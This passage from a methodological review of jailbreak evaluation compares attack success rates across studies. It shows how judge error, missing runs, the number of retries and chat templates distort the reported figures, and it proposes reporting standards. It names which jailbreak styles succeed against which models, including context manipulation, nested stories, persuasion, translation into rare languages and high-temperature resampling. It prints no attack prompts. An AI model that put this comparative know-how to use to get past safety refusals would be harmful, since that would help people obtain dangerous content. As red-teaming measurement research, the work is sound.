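Much of the gap already appears with single messages, so conversation does not explain that part of it. In Chang and colleagues' single-turn test, attacks on Gemma succeeded 15.33% of the time, the fourth-highest rate among the eight models but far below 62.8% or 67%.

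The mix of prompts is a likely cause. In Chang and colleagues' breakdown by attack category, attempts to manipulate the context succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma. That is more than twice its single-turn average and nearly the rate for Mistral Large 2 (35.8%), the weakest model overall. The rate in this category was 25.1% for Qwen3 32B and 5.1% for gpt-oss-20b. Jaiswal and colleagues' prompts often assign an identity or tell the model to discard its earlier context, so they may be more like this category than like the average prompt in Cisco's database.

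The judges also applied different standards. Jaiswal and colleagues count partial help as a success, while Chang and colleagues count a conversation only if it achieves the malicious goal. A muddled reply that starts to help could pass the first standard and fail the second, and a model with one billion parameters is likely to give such replies.

Gemma's rate rose only modestly from single messages to conversations, while every other model's rate at least quadrupled. This would be consistent with the idea that such a small model may lose track of long conversations. However, Gemma gave harmful replies to most of Jaiswal and colleagues' jailbreak set, and their prompts included long ones with several steps. Those results may not carry over to conversations, where the model has to connect the latest question with earlier ones instead of receiving everything in one message. No study has tested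 the idea directly. Researchers could do so by running the same conversations on Gemma 3 1B and larger Gemma 3 models, and recording separately whether each model refused and whether its answer was useful.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many researchers have not made that distinction. A common method, which Zou and colleagues used in 2023, is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count the reply as a success if none appear, even if it is nonsense.

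In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to measure whether the answer to a forbidden request is useful. As *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* summarises it, StrongREJECT makes the case that unreliable judges can inflate published success rates. A language model first decides whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the scoring rule as

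score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales. With two ratings of 4, a reply scores 0.75.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B and judged the replies in three ways: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success. Each rate below covers 50 requests on each of the three models.

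| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| A story within a story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under two of the methods and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that went to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If the 2.7% is right, the phrase search counted about 96% of the failed attempts as successes, so at least one judge is inaccurate enough to explain the whole role-play gap. But Pathade's scoring had more parts than a phrase search and may have been much more accurate.

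The nested-story attack, which is similar to a persona attack, had a success rate of 0%, 37% or 66% depending on the judge. None of the three judges was consistently the strictest or the most lenient. They also didn't always judge the same reply. When an attack produced several replies, the phrase search and Qwen3 counted a success if any reply passed, but the classifier judged only one, which a separate program chose.

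The results also don't establish that Qwen3's judgments were correct. Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT's accuracy with a different model as judge, so their checks don't show how accurate it is with Qwen3. Qwen3 also helped write or steer two of the attacks it later judged.

### When three judges score the same reply

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measured how closely judges agree. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B attacked three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models judged every reply on a scale from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them scored the reply 4 or higher.

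Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, and all three judges gave each of those conversations at least a 4. The judges mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was flat (1) or softer (2). For example, they scored GPT-5.2's first reply to a request for a phishing email 1, 2 and 1. Such differences don't affect the success rate when the threshold is 4. But Owiredu-Ashley also reports several rounds in which one judge alone would have reached a different verdict from the panel.

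Three judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake, and the experiment used the panel's own verdict as its standard. Each model also judged its own replies, and the experiment was too small to detect any favouritism. Agreement may be lower for small open-weight models if more of their replies are partly helpful or incoherent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated scorers were inconsistent on two Llama 3 models.

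### How judge errors swamp a low rate

A judge with a small error rate can still distort a result badly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% correctly identifies 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attempts as successes. If an attack really succeeds 1% of the time, the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge counts 590 successes, of which 95 are real and 495 are failures. If an attack really succeeds 60% of the time, the same judge measures 59%.

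These errors also make differences between resistant models look smaller. If two models have true rates of 1% and 3%, the measured rates are 5.9% and 7.7%, so a threefold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.3.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

But at low rates, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is 4% rather than 5%, a measured rate of 5.9% means a true rate of about 2.1%, and if it is 6%, the formula gives a negative number. To estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,800 failed attempts.

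A judge's error rate depends on the kind of reply. Bugnot and colleagues' safety classifier disagreed with human labels in 5.65% of cases on a public dataset, but false positives probably don't account for much of the study's low role-play success rates of 1.7% to 8.3%. Two of the study's other techniques succeeded in 0.0% of 520 attempts on both GPT models, so the judges can't have passed 5% of those failures. This is presumably because the replies were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and because a second classifier also had to agree.

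If a judge's errors differ between models, it can report different success rates for attacks that work equally often. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and a judge classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because on the first system the judge counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, while on the second it counts 90% and 30%.

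In one published case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Using the same judge throughout a study is therefore not enough to make its rates comparable.

### Missing and empty replies

Many runs in Jaiswal and colleagues' jailbreak test never produced a reply, so the choice of denominator can change the reported rates considerably. The table shows the rates calculated in three ways. The middle column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, given the observed count.

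| Model | Missing runs as failures | Completed runs only (95% interval) | Missing runs as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 49 of 73 (67%) | 49 of 53: 92% (82–97%) | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 of 73 (49%) | 36 of 52: 69% (56–80%) | 78% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 of 73 (11%) | 8 of 55: 15% (8–26%) | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 of 73 (10%) | 7 of 42: 17% (8–31%) | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 1 of 73 (1%) | 1 of 55: 2% (0.3–10%) | 26% |
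| Qwen3 4B | 0 of 73 (0%) | No completed runs | 100% |

Across all six models, the success rate is 23% if missing runs count as failures and 39% if they are excluded. Qwen3 1.7B looks slightly weaker than Llama 3.2 1B under the first method and slightly stronger under the second, but the intervals overlap so widely that neither order means much.

The rate for completed runs is the better estimate only if the missing runs would have had similar results. They may not have, because refusals are usually short, so runs that exceed the time limit could more often be long, compliant replies. The outer columns show the full range that the data allow. Gemma 3 1B is highly vulnerable at both ends of its range, while the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 52% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0% to 100% for Qwen3 4B.

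Attempts can also fail because of the attacker. In preliminary tests by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, so he trained a separate attacker model. That model still refused to write three messages, all in conversations with Gemini. In early runs of up to 30 turns, it also drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A scorer who looks only at the outcome would attribute all these failures to the target's defences.

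Empty replies are harder to classify because they can result from a blocked answer, which means the attack failed, or from a software fault, which means the attack wasn't tested. Jaiswal and colleagues define a separate category for empty replies, but their table of injection results gives only the number of harmful replies and the resulting rate. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, which often returned nothing, therefore have the same result, 0 out of 94, as DeepSeek-R1 7B, which more often refused in words. A table with separate counts for harmful replies, harmless replies, empty replies and unfinished runs would distinguish these cases.

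### What a true zero means

Even if a model answers all 94 prompts harmlessly, its true rate may be above zero. With no successes in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to

1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²)

For n = 94 the upper end is 3.84 ÷ 97.84, or 3.9%, so a model with a true rate of up to about 4% could plausibly have produced the same result.

The interval widens as usable replies disappear. If only 20 of Mistral's 94 replies had contained any text, the upper end would be 16%.

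A confidence interval covers only chance variation among prompts of the same kind, so no interval calculated from the injection set could have predicted Llama 3.2 3B's 36 harmful replies on the jailbreak set.

### The best of many tries

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three versions of the attack success rate: the average over attempts, the share of requests with at least one success, and the share of requests on which at least one of several variants of the attack worked.

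Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that measured two attacks' success rates differently. The newer attack could generate 392 replies to each request and submit the most promising, while the older one had a single reply. The paper reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for the newer attack and 31% for the older one, and concluded that the newer attack was more effective. But extra tries alone can raise a success rate, since an attempt with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

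Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first measured 32% for the story attack, with one reply per request, and 64% for an attack that rewords the request, with up to 25 replies. When both attacks had up to five replies, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

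An attacker who can send the same question many times may have little need for an attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each and at a very high temperature, and got at least one successful reply on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% for this model with one plain attempt per question, and 88% for the best of their 17 attacks. The 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, because the judges differed and some of the questions are hardly harmful, but most of the attacks stayed below 60% on this model. Attacks should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of tries per request.

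### What a comparable study has to report

For a reader to compare a success rate with one from another study, both papers need to supply the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, chat template, temperature and maximum reply length |
| System prompt | Full text, or a statement that there was none |
| Requests and attack prompts | Where they came from and how the researchers selected them |
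| Attempts | Replies per request, when an attack stops, and whether one success is enough |
| Baseline | The same requests without an attack, with the same number of attempts |
| Judge | Definition of success, and error rates against human labels for each model and attack |
| Runs | Counts of completed, empty and unfinished runs, and of attacks never sent |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each rate |

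The chat template is the fixed format, including special markers between speakers, in which software presents a conversation to the model. It matters particularly for open-weight models because whoever runs a downloaded model has to apply the template correctly, whereas a company that serves a closed model does this for its users. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* cites a 2024 study, *Bag of Tricks*, which found that the template, the system prompt, the attacking model and the number of attempts all materially change the success rate.

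HarmBench found that measured success rates fell when the maximum reply length increased. Extra text at the end shouldn't make a harmful reply harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors vary with length.

Several replies to one request, like several attacks in one conversation, are not independent tests, so the interval should be based on the number of requests, not replies.

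Researchers can also save the replies and let others rescore them. Owiredu-Ashley released the conversation logs and the judges' explanations but withheld the attack prompts, so researchers can publish evidence without publishing a working attack. Replies that contain dangerous instructions would need restricted access. If Pathade and Bugnot et al. shared their role-play replies this way, someone could score both sets with one validated judge and find out how much of the 80-point gap comes from the scoring.
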